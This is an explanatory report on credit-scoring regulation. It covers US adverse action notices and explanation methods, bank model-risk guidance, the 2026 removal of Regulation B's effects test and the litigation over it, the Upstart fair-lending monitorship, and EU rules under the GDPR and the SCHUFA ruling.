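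A lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application under Regulation B. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards. "Other", a reason given by some of the language models in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage experiment, would also not be specific enough. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and explain her rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. The factors that lowered her score may differ from the lender's reasons. For example, the lender may have refused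 her because of her income, which credit reports don't contain.

Suppose the woman who wanted $10,000 gets 180 points on a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200, and the lender plans to give her two reasons for the denial. The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing them. One compares her points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for applicants who only just passed. The figures below are invented.

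| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 72 | 54 |
| Card balances | 45 | 60 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 41 | 47 |
| Income | 50 | 52 | 46 |
| Total | 180 | 225 | 202 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on her payment record (22 points) and her card balances (15 points). Compared with those who just passed, she falls furthest short on the length of her credit history (12 points) and her card balances (10 points), and only 4 points short on her payment record. So one lender would tell her that she has paid late too often, and another with the same scorecard would tell her that her credit history is too short. She can start paying on time, but she can do little about a short history except wait. Both notices comply with the regulation, and the commentary also allows any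 other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

A complex model may have no separate points to compare, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Suppose such a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 8%, above the lender's limit of 7%, and a reference applicant's at 1%. The applicant has large card balances, several cards near their limits, and a new job. The model adds 5 percentage points for having one or both of the card problems, and 2 points for the new job.

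One way to find the reasons is to change one fact at a time. Fixing either card problem alone leaves her risk at 8%, because the other remains. If she had been in her job longer, her risk would fall to 6% and she would get the loan. This method therefore gives her new job as the only reason.

Another common method uses Shapley values. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the increase each one causes. A card problem adds 5 points if it comes before the other card problem and nothing if it comes after, so each averages 2.5 points. The new job always adds 2 points. The notice would now list the two card problems first. Both explanations are accurate, but the first identifies the quickest route to approval and the second describes what raised her risk. A different reference applicant could change the order again. The lender or its software vendor makes these choices, and the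 applicant never learns that they were made.

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse vague or missing reasons by pointing to the complexity of an algorithm. It also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample checklist of reasons that comes with Regulation B. In one of the bureau's examples, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she uses. Giving her only "purchasing history" as the reason would probably not be enough.

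The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from either circular, and the CFPB's 2026 rule did not amend the regulation's section on notices. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest statement that lenders have to check whether their explanations match their models.

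### Guidance from bank supervisors

Bank supervisors also examine how banks build and use models. In Bulletin 1997-24, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised them to use a credit score only for the products and customers it suited, to monitor how well it predicted, and to track overrides, in which staff approve someone below the cut-off or refuse someone above it. The bulletin's appendix on fair lending indicated that a variable with a disparate impact was easier to defend if it had both a statistical link to repayment and an understandable relationship to the applicant's creditworthiness. Regulation B does not require an understandable relationship, and a flexible model can easily find variables that predict default for no obvious reason.

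In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. It covered all bank models, including credit scoring models. The agencies expected banks to validate models before using them, compare predictions with results, keep records, and review each model at least once a year. They also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough authority to get a model changed.

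On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin the same day in a separate document, *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 is general and has no section on credit scores or fair lending.

The text, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps much of the earlier advice, including validation, monitoring and effective challenge. The agencies write that model development is "not purely a technical exercise" and involves significant subjectivity, and that the developer's judgment shapes a model's design, inputs, assumptions and method.

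The new guidance is narrower than the old. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies on many complex models may need it too. They exclude generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks are to rely on their own governance for those systems. The guidance would therefore not cover a bank's use of a general-purpose language model to assess loan applications, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still apply. Other machine-learning models are still covered by the guidance. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

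The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 guidance included any adverse consequences. A bank may lose very little money when a score leads it to wrongly refuse many members of a small group, so this definition gives it little reason to look for the problem.

The biggest change is that the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was not binding law either, but it contained no such promise. The agencies keep the power, in a footnote, to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit score would have to link that omission to such a violation or practice. This weakens the process rules just as the main outcome rule for credit has been removed from Regulation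 B.

### The dispute over the effects test

The Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. The CFPB proposed to remove it in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026. Since July 21, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Using a neutral variable that acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic now violates the regulation only if someone designed or applied the variable to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

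This change matters especially for automated scores. The official commentary still states that scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. If that is right, very little in the Act could apply under the rule to a score that uses no barred variables, however unequal its results.

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. Employment law forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids a seller to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of"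 the listed characteristics. The CFPB compares this with a ban in the age discrimination law that also doesn't mention effects. In a 2005 case, justices who disagreed about another part of that law agreed that this ban did not cover disparate impact.

One part of the 2015 ruling seems to contradict the CFPB. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also covers disparate impact, although that section contains no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that the same section protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the other listed characteristics, and that nobody would need this protection if the law banned only intentional discrimination. By contrast, it argues, the exemptions in the credit Act allow what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a sound scoring system, so they give no sign that Congress was thinking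 about unintended effects.

The CFPB accepts that congressional reports from the 1970s support the effects test, but argues that reports cannot add a test that the statute lacks. Supporters of the rule added that the reports appeared in 1975 and 1976, after Congress had written the basic ban. The bureau also argues that its reading suits the Act's purpose, because fear of liability may lead lenders to take race into account when they design their policies, or to abandon new methods that would expand credit. The bureau mentions doubts about whether disparate impact liability is constitutional but does not decide the question.

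Critics read the phrase "on the basis of" differently. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used it in its 1971 *Griggs* ruling, which held that employers must remove unnecessary barriers that "operate invidiously to discriminate on the basis of" race. Congress passed the credit Act three years later. Consumer groups noted in their comments that the Act uses "because" in its bans concerning public assistance and consumer rights, and argued that "on the basis of," used for race and sex, should therefore mean something different. The CFPB replies that the difference is probably grammatical, and that the Court in *Griggs* used the two phrases interchangeably.

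The groups also cite the section on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a violation was intentional. They argue that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB interprets it as referring to degrees of intent, such as the difference between purposeful and reckless conduct.

The critics also rely on the Act's history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal agencies agreed that the Act covers disparate impact. Bills to restrict the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the Act covers disparate impact and two others that have assumed so, but objects that none of them analysed the text. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other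 plaintiffs also cite Congress's aim of making credit equally available to all creditworthy customers, and argue that a developer can build past discrimination into a model without intending to.

On the text alone, the CFPB probably has the better argument. The phrase from *Griggs* comes from the Court's opinion, while the employment statute combined "because of" with wording about effects. The failed bills are weak evidence, since Congress rejects bills for many reasons. The critics' best textual argument is the home-loan section of the Fair Housing Act, where the Court found disparate impact in similarly plain wording with little explanation. Their historical evidence is strong, since the Senate report addresses this exact question. The outcome will therefore depend largely on how much weight judges give to history when the text doesn't mention effects. A blog post by Consumer Finance Monitor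 (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

Two lawsuits could bring the question before it. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026, with the California non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders check their models for discrimination. The two companies report that they have lost work because lenders need fewer such checks. They have a financial interest in the case, but if their claim is true, it is early evidence that lenders had been checking their models because of the effects test.

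The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027 under Judge Beryl Howell's timetable, so a decision before then is unlikely. The loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed the second suit, which Rouzer announced on October 29. It is before a federal court in Massachusetts. Both suits also challenge other parts of the rule, including a ban on for-profit lenders using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

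Lenders have little reason to wait for the result. The Act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A victory for the plaintiffs would therefore mostly affect future lending.

### What still applies

Disparate treatment remains illegal for every kind of loan. A lender that picked a variable to exclude Hispanic applicants would break the law, but an applicant would have to prove the lender's motive. This is difficult when a developer can truthfully say that the variable improved the model's predictions.

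The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, but it does not cover credit cards, car loans, student loans or most personal loans. The Act might protect the woman who applied for $10,000 if she wanted the money to repair her house, but not if she wanted to buy a car.

State law fills some of the gap. New Jersey's rule of December 2025 covers home lending, among other fields. Romero reports that, in the suit to overturn it, the Mortgage Bankers Association says the rule lets a claimant use census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. That burden of proof, as this opponent of the rule describes it, resembles the duty that Black and colleagues proposed. The association argues that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.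 Other states have taken different routes. Colorado, for example, has a statute on automated decisions in several fields.

Massachusetts has used existing law against particular design choices. On July 10, 2025, its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. Her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) sets out the allegations, which the settlement resolved without a trial.

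One allegation concerned a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with a particular college. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different results because one had attended a college whose former students often defaulted. The office alleged that, for one of Earnest's products, this variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants in approvals and loan terms. A college's default rate may well help predict repayment, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to remove it.

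Earnest also had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused applications based on immigration status. Regulation B lets a lender consider immigration status when it bears on the lender's ability to recover the debt. A knockout rule goes further, because it refuses the applicant regardless of the rest of the application. Changing a model's variables or weights would not help someone excluded by such a rule.

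The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest trained models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and failed to test its models for disparate impact, though testing might have revealed the problem with the college variable. A model trained on such decisions can reproduce the habits of loan staff instead of predicting who will repay. The office also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness.

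Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and stop using both the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule. It also agreed to set up a governance structure for its use of AI, adopt written policies on responsible and lawful use, and report regularly to the attorney general.

No rule specifically banned the college variable before the settlement, and the settlement binds only Earnest. Another lender could use the same variable but would have to judge the legal risk itself. The attorney general relied on both state and federal law, so the loss of the federal effects test weakens only the federal part of a similar case. In April 2024, Campbell had warned companies that existing state consumer protection and discrimination laws apply to AI.

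The table compares what limited each design choice in 2024 and in December 2026. "Effects rules elsewhere" means disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act for home loans, or under state law where it applies.

| Design choice | 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of default | No specific limit; effects test on the outcome | No specific limit; effects rules elsewhere |
| Credit report data | Fair Credit Reporting Act duties on accuracy, old entries and disputes | Same |
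| Race, sex and similar variables | Banned under Regulation B | Same |
| Age as a variable | Allowed in a system that meets the four conditions, if it does not penalise applicants of 62 or over | Same |
| Neutral variables, such as a college's default rate | Ban on intentional proxies; effects test | Ban on intentional proxies; effects rules elsewhere |
| Choice among equally accurate models | Less discriminatory alternative under the effects test | Effects rules elsewhere |
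| Cut-off | Lender's choice, subject to the effects test | Lender's choice, subject to effects rules elsewhere |
| Validation and monitoring at banks | SR 11-7; OCC Bulletin 1997-24 for national banks | SR 26-2, mainly for banks above $30 billion; no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Use of generative AI at banks | No specific exclusion from SR 11-7 | Outside SR 26-2; the bank's own governance |
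| Method of finding reasons for refusal | Several methods allowed under Regulation B | Same; Circular 2022-03 withdrawn in May 2025 |

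## Upstart's lending model and the dispute over a fairer alternative

Until July 2026, the effects test in Regulation B could require a lender to switch to a fairer model that met its business needs about as well. Regulators and courts never settled how much accuracy the lender had to give up. Upstart, whose software decides loan applications for banks, spent more than three years on fairness testing with two advocacy groups and an independent monitor. They agreed on most of the method but not on how much accuracy a lender had to give up for a fairer model.

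### The complaint about education data

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014, aiming to approve more people with short credit histories. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains how the system works. An applicant must first meet the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank. Upstart's model then estimates how likely she is to default and how likely she is to repay early, which would cost the investor interest. A second program turns these estimates into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, the system rejects her application.

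The bank's maximum rate therefore works as the cut-off for approval. A bank with a low maximum may refuse more people and show a larger racial gap in approvals, while one with a high maximum may show a larger racial gap in prices.

The model also considered where applicants had studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions, and concluded that they paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* The law firm's advisers included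 the statistical consultancy BLDS, which joined the 2026 lawsuit over the effects test.

Upstart changed its education variables before the testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average entrance exam scores. It also adjusted the incomes for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model therefore treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. No rule prescribed this adjustment. The monitor tested the model only after the change, so the results don't show whether the adjustment helped.

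### Testing for proxies

The monitor first checked whether any variable acted as a proxy. Upstart, like regulators, estimates applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group.

Relman Colfax then used two simpler models to guess borrowers' race from the variables available to Upstart's model, and compared the results with random guesses based on each group's share of borrowers. Its 2022 report, which has the same title, repeated the test for sex and age. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more members of a group and wrongly includes fewer other people.

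| Characteristic | Random guesses | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The variables helped little in predicting an applicant's race, slightly more in predicting sex, and a great deal in predicting age. The monitor also examined them one at a time and found several strong predictors of age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree, but none of race or sex.

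The monitor then checked whether the age-related variables were useful other than as proxies for age. It retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without these variables. As in the Federal Reserve's proxy test, a variable that only indicated a borrower's group should not improve predictions within that group. These variables still improved them slightly, so the monitor concluded that they were not just proxies for being 62 or over. The result is weaker evidence that they were not proxies for age in general, because a variable could still help by separating 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds.

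Upstart already capped some of these variables. For example, a lender might treat every credit account older than ten years as ten years old, so the model can't identify the oldest borrowers. The monitor recommended a tighter cap for unconventional variables such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted it.

The test can miss proxies because a flexible model can combine variables into new ones. Suppose half the people in each of two racial groups rent their homes, and half in each group have a store card. Neither fact alone helps predict anyone's group. But if the renters have the cards in one group and the homeowners have them in the other, the two facts together identify everyone's group. A random forest can also use such combinations, so its weak result for race is somewhat reassuring. But it was predicting estimates of race, which are unreliable, and its result can't show which combinations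 Upstart's own model had formed. Relman Colfax therefore could not rule out proxies, and suggested that Upstart keep considering whether to use a model that is easier to interpret.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor looked for alternatives only if a gap between groups was statistically significant and large enough to matter. For approvals, large enough meant an adverse impact ratio below 0.90. For interest rates, it meant a standardised mean difference above 0.30. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely rates vary. If Black applicants were offered 23% on average, white applicants 21%, and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the result would be 2/5 = 0.40, which is above the threshold.

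The four-fifths rule would have set the threshold for the ratio of approval rates at 0.80. Relman Colfax chose a stricter one partly because a lender can rebuild an automated model and measure the effect of each change, which is much harder with most hiring tests. A threshold also prevents a trivial loss for one group from blocking a good alternative. In the firm's example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

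The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three quarters that the monitor reported on, the last of them in early 2022. No other group's ratio was that low, and no gap in interest rates exceeded 0.30. The public reports leave out the ratios themselves to protect Upstart's commercial information. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not prove a violation.

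The search had four steps:

- drop some of the model's variables, using an optimisation program to choose promising combinations
- adjust the settings that control how the model learns
- retrain the model
- measure its error and the gaps between groups

The monitor used racial data to compare the resulting models, but race was not an input to any of them. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for some group. It focused on two of the many models it produced, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model.

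| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Expected annual return for investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models reduced the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 reduced it more and brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either model, because it receives a fee for each loan. The lenders and investors would have borne any losses, but Upstart depends on their money.

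The profit figures probably make the alternatives look worse than they are. They were calculated as if the existing model predicted every loan correctly, so any disagreement with it counts as an error by the alternative. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The figures also leave out good borrowers the existing model rejected.

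Upstart's error score combines mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment. When the monitor tested default alone, Model 2 did as well as the existing model, so its extra error seems to have come mostly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who later defaulted but was less likely to mistake good borrowers for defaulters.

According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in lending. If that is right, Model 2 may have given up almost nothing that the law protects. Relman Colfax thought predicting early repayment would probably also count as a legitimate need, but noted that the question was unsettled. The default test was also fairly coarse, because it measured how well the models separated defaulters from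 other borrowers, and a lender needs more exact probabilities to set interest rates.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

### When two models count as equally accurate

The monitor, Relman Colfax, based its standard on the uncertainty in Upstart's own accuracy tests. Upstart used cross-validation, which divides past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. Upstart repeated this until it had tested the model on every part, then averaged the error scores. Relman Colfax calculated that the average from five parts had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the tests on similar loans, the new average would have about a 68% chance of being within 10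 points of the first, and a 95% chance of being within 20.

The monitor called this range the uncertainty interval. It reasoned that Upstart had deployed its model knowing that the error might be 10 points higher than measured, and so must have found that acceptable. An alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse should also be acceptable. Model 2 met this standard. Model 4 would have met it only with the wider 95% range, which the monitor considered harder to defend because the alternative's own score is uncertain too.

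The approach has a legal precedent in hiring, where courts have allowed employers to group close test scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as equal. Black and colleagues, who proposed the duty to search, cite the monitor's interval as an example of the margin within which two models should count as equivalent.

Upstart instead tests both models on the same parts of the data, at least 15 times, and looks at the difference between them each time. The invented figures below show why the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

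| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 3 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| 4 | 490 | 497 | 7 |
| 5 | 510 | 513 | 3 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The existing model's scores have a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Dividing this by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative is only 5 points worse, so it falls within the monitor's interval. The differences in the last column vary much less, because some parts contain loans that both models find hard to predict, and comparing the models part by part removes this shared variation. The standard error of the differences is only about 0.7 points, so by Upstart's method the alternative is almost certainly less accurate.

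Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter to a lender, which is what the monitor wanted to know. The uncertainty interval isn't an ideal measure of that either, because it tends to shrink as a lender collects more data, while the effect of a 5-point error on each loan stays the same. With Upstart's 15 tests, the interval would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow because the tests reuse the same loans.

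Upstart's practices partly support each side. It accepts a lot of uncertainty whenever it launches a model. But it also typically adopts an update if the error improves significantly and by at least 1 point, which suggests that it considers 4.8 points worth having.

The monitor also tested whether differences of this size last. It trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better than the baseline on two of the five parts of that data.

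This result has several weaknesses:

- The test used a single simplified model, because Upstart's full model had already learned from the later loans.
- The monitor used loans up to early 2021 to decide which variables to drop, so information from the test period leaked into the alternative. It couldn't tell which way this affected the result.
- The data covered only people who had received loans, so it couldn't show how either model would have judged the people Upstart refused.

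The test is weak evidence because it covers only one quarter of loans for one pair of models, but it suggests that a small advantage measured during development can disappear when the economy or the mix of applicants changes.

### The impasse

Relman Colfax's final report (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all its recommendations. Upstart began testing for proxies in a similar way, accepted the 0.90 threshold and agreed not to reduce one group's disparity by creating a significant new one for another group. But it refused to treat every model within the uncertainty interval as good enough.

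Upstart argued that it differs from a bank that can choose to accept less accuracy, because it sells predictions and the lenders and investors who supply its capital are sensitive to small errors. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the reckless lending before the mortgage crisis. This argument about accuracy is stronger against Model 4 than against Model 2, which predicted default as well as the existing model.

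The monitor mainly worried that requiring an alternative to match the original model's measured accuracy would make the search pointless. Developers tune a model to get the best score on one measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. If even a tiny loss disqualifies an alternative, the lender will rarely adopt one, and the testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's team, told American Banker that lenders who expect half a percentage point of measured performance to decide their profits are "probably kidding" themselves, since models can be far off when the population changes.

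The monitor may have overstated how rarely a lender would find an equally accurate alternative. In experiments by Laufer and colleagues, some simple searches reduced disparities with no significant loss of accuracy, although the models were less finely tuned than a commercial one. Upstart also reported that it could improve fairness without losing accuracy through adversarial debiasing, in which a second model measures the disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training. Relman Colfax did not verify the results. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the technique to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used below 0.90.

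The two sides also emphasised different kinds of fairness. Upstart checks whether its model overpredicts default for any group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, explain why this test can conflict with equal approval rates. A lender could close an approval gap by approving members of a disadvantaged group at random, but some of them would then default and be worse off. But a model can predict each group's average default rate correctly and still refuse many reliable borrowers in one group, because it can't tell them apart from the risky ones. A lender therefore needs to look at both prediction errors and approval rates for each group.

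Upstart told American Banker that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional one, and its *2025 Access to Credit Report* makes a similar comparison for 2025. The traditional model in these comparisons is a hypothetical one that Upstart built. A model can also improve greatly on older methods and still leave an avoidable gap between groups.

Despite the impasse, the parties jointly recommended that all lenders test their models regularly and that regulators explain which methods they consider effective, including how to judge whether an alternative meets a lender's needs. They also asked for public data on personal loans, car loans and credit cards like the data that already exist for mortgages. Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*, published after the monitorship, goes further, recommending that regulators define an approval gap that should trigger more testing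 and create a test for how much accuracy a lender may give up for a more inclusive model.

### What lenders and researchers do about the threshold

Regulators have not set such a limit, and lenders choose very different ones. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Some described lenders that build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. A former regulator knew of several companies that would accept no loss of performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC mattered. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter, so a change that small would affect about one pair in a million.

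Whether a lender adopts a fairer alternative often depends on an internal argument. Fair lending staff can recommend the alternative, but business executives usually decide whether its cost is acceptable. Many lenders also limit their search to removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. One bank often skipped testing models that used ordinary credit data, because its staff weren't sure what they would change.

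Two interviewees objected to a double standard. One said that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they rebuild it, but refuse to accept a similar loss for a fairer model. The monitor had made the same argument. This tolerance is probably a better basis for a limit than the uncertainty interval, because the lender has already decided that a loss of this size isn't worth fixing, and the figure doesn't shrink when the lender collects more data. A lender could object that the fairer model will also lose accuracy over time, so the two losses may add up.

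Several people in the interviews said they would welcome a numerical limit from the regulator. Kareem Saleh, who runs the testing company FairPlay AI, told American Banker that he doubted regulators would resolve the question, and other experts warned that lenders would game any fixed measure. Black and colleagues also found that unclear rules had allowed some lenders to try more effective methods and given others an excuse to do very little. A limit on accuracy loss need not restrict the search method, but it would have to specify how to measure accuracy, because a 1% change in AUC and a 1% change in profit can mean very different things for the same model.

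*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which a model is a less discriminatory alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, with an improvement on at least one of these. A model with a higher average error must be worse for at least one of the two groups, so Model 2 would fail on its measured score. The paper also offers a statistical test that assumes no alternative exists unless the evidence shows otherwise. When the data are unclear, this test favours the lender, while the monitor's interval favours the alternative.

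The pressure on lenders to settle the question has since weakened. In the interviews, staff said they searched for alternatives mainly because bank examiners expected it, and that lawsuits worried them less. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The CFPB stopped pursuing bias cases based only on statistics even before it removed the effects test. The interviews took place before the removal, so they don't show how many lenders have kept searching.

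Consumer protection law offers another way to judge the loss of accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) examines laws against unfair business practices. Every state has such laws, although seven exempt most lenders. Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A court applying this test to Model 2 could weigh the harm to the people refused under the existing model against any benefit of its accuracy to other borrowers, such as lower interest rates. It would not have to decide whether the two models were equally accurate, and the lender's extra profit would not count by itself. But regulators have not made clear what counts as a substantial injury when a model refuses someone, or when an applicant could reasonably have avoided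 it. In 2023, a federal court also threw out the CFPB's attempt to examine lenders for discrimination under this standard, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

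## Credit scoring rules in the European Union

The European Union regulates credit scores mainly through three laws and has no close equivalent of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered almost every use of personal data since 2018. The revised Consumer Credit Directive sets out how lenders must check that a borrower can repay, and its rules apply from November 20, 2026. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its duties for credit scores apply from December 2, 2027. Lenders must also obey general discrimination law, which may matter most when a score disadvantages a whole group.

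### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

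These rights are hard to use when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, addressed this problem in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the variables and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

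The CJEU ruled that calculating the score can itself be the decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the judges considered the term broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

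The judges also reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

The ruling applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the CJEU did not say how strongly. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, while another checks such applicants' payslips and refuses 600. The score clearly counts as the decision at the first bank, but probably not at the second. A score's legal status can therefore depend on how a lender uses it, which the company that built the score may not control.

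Where the ruling applies, scoring is illegal unless an exception covers it. The German court looked to national law for an exception. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act lets a company use a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the prediction. The score can't be based on address data alone, and the company must tell people beforehand if it uses their address. An unpaid debt counts only under certain conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it.

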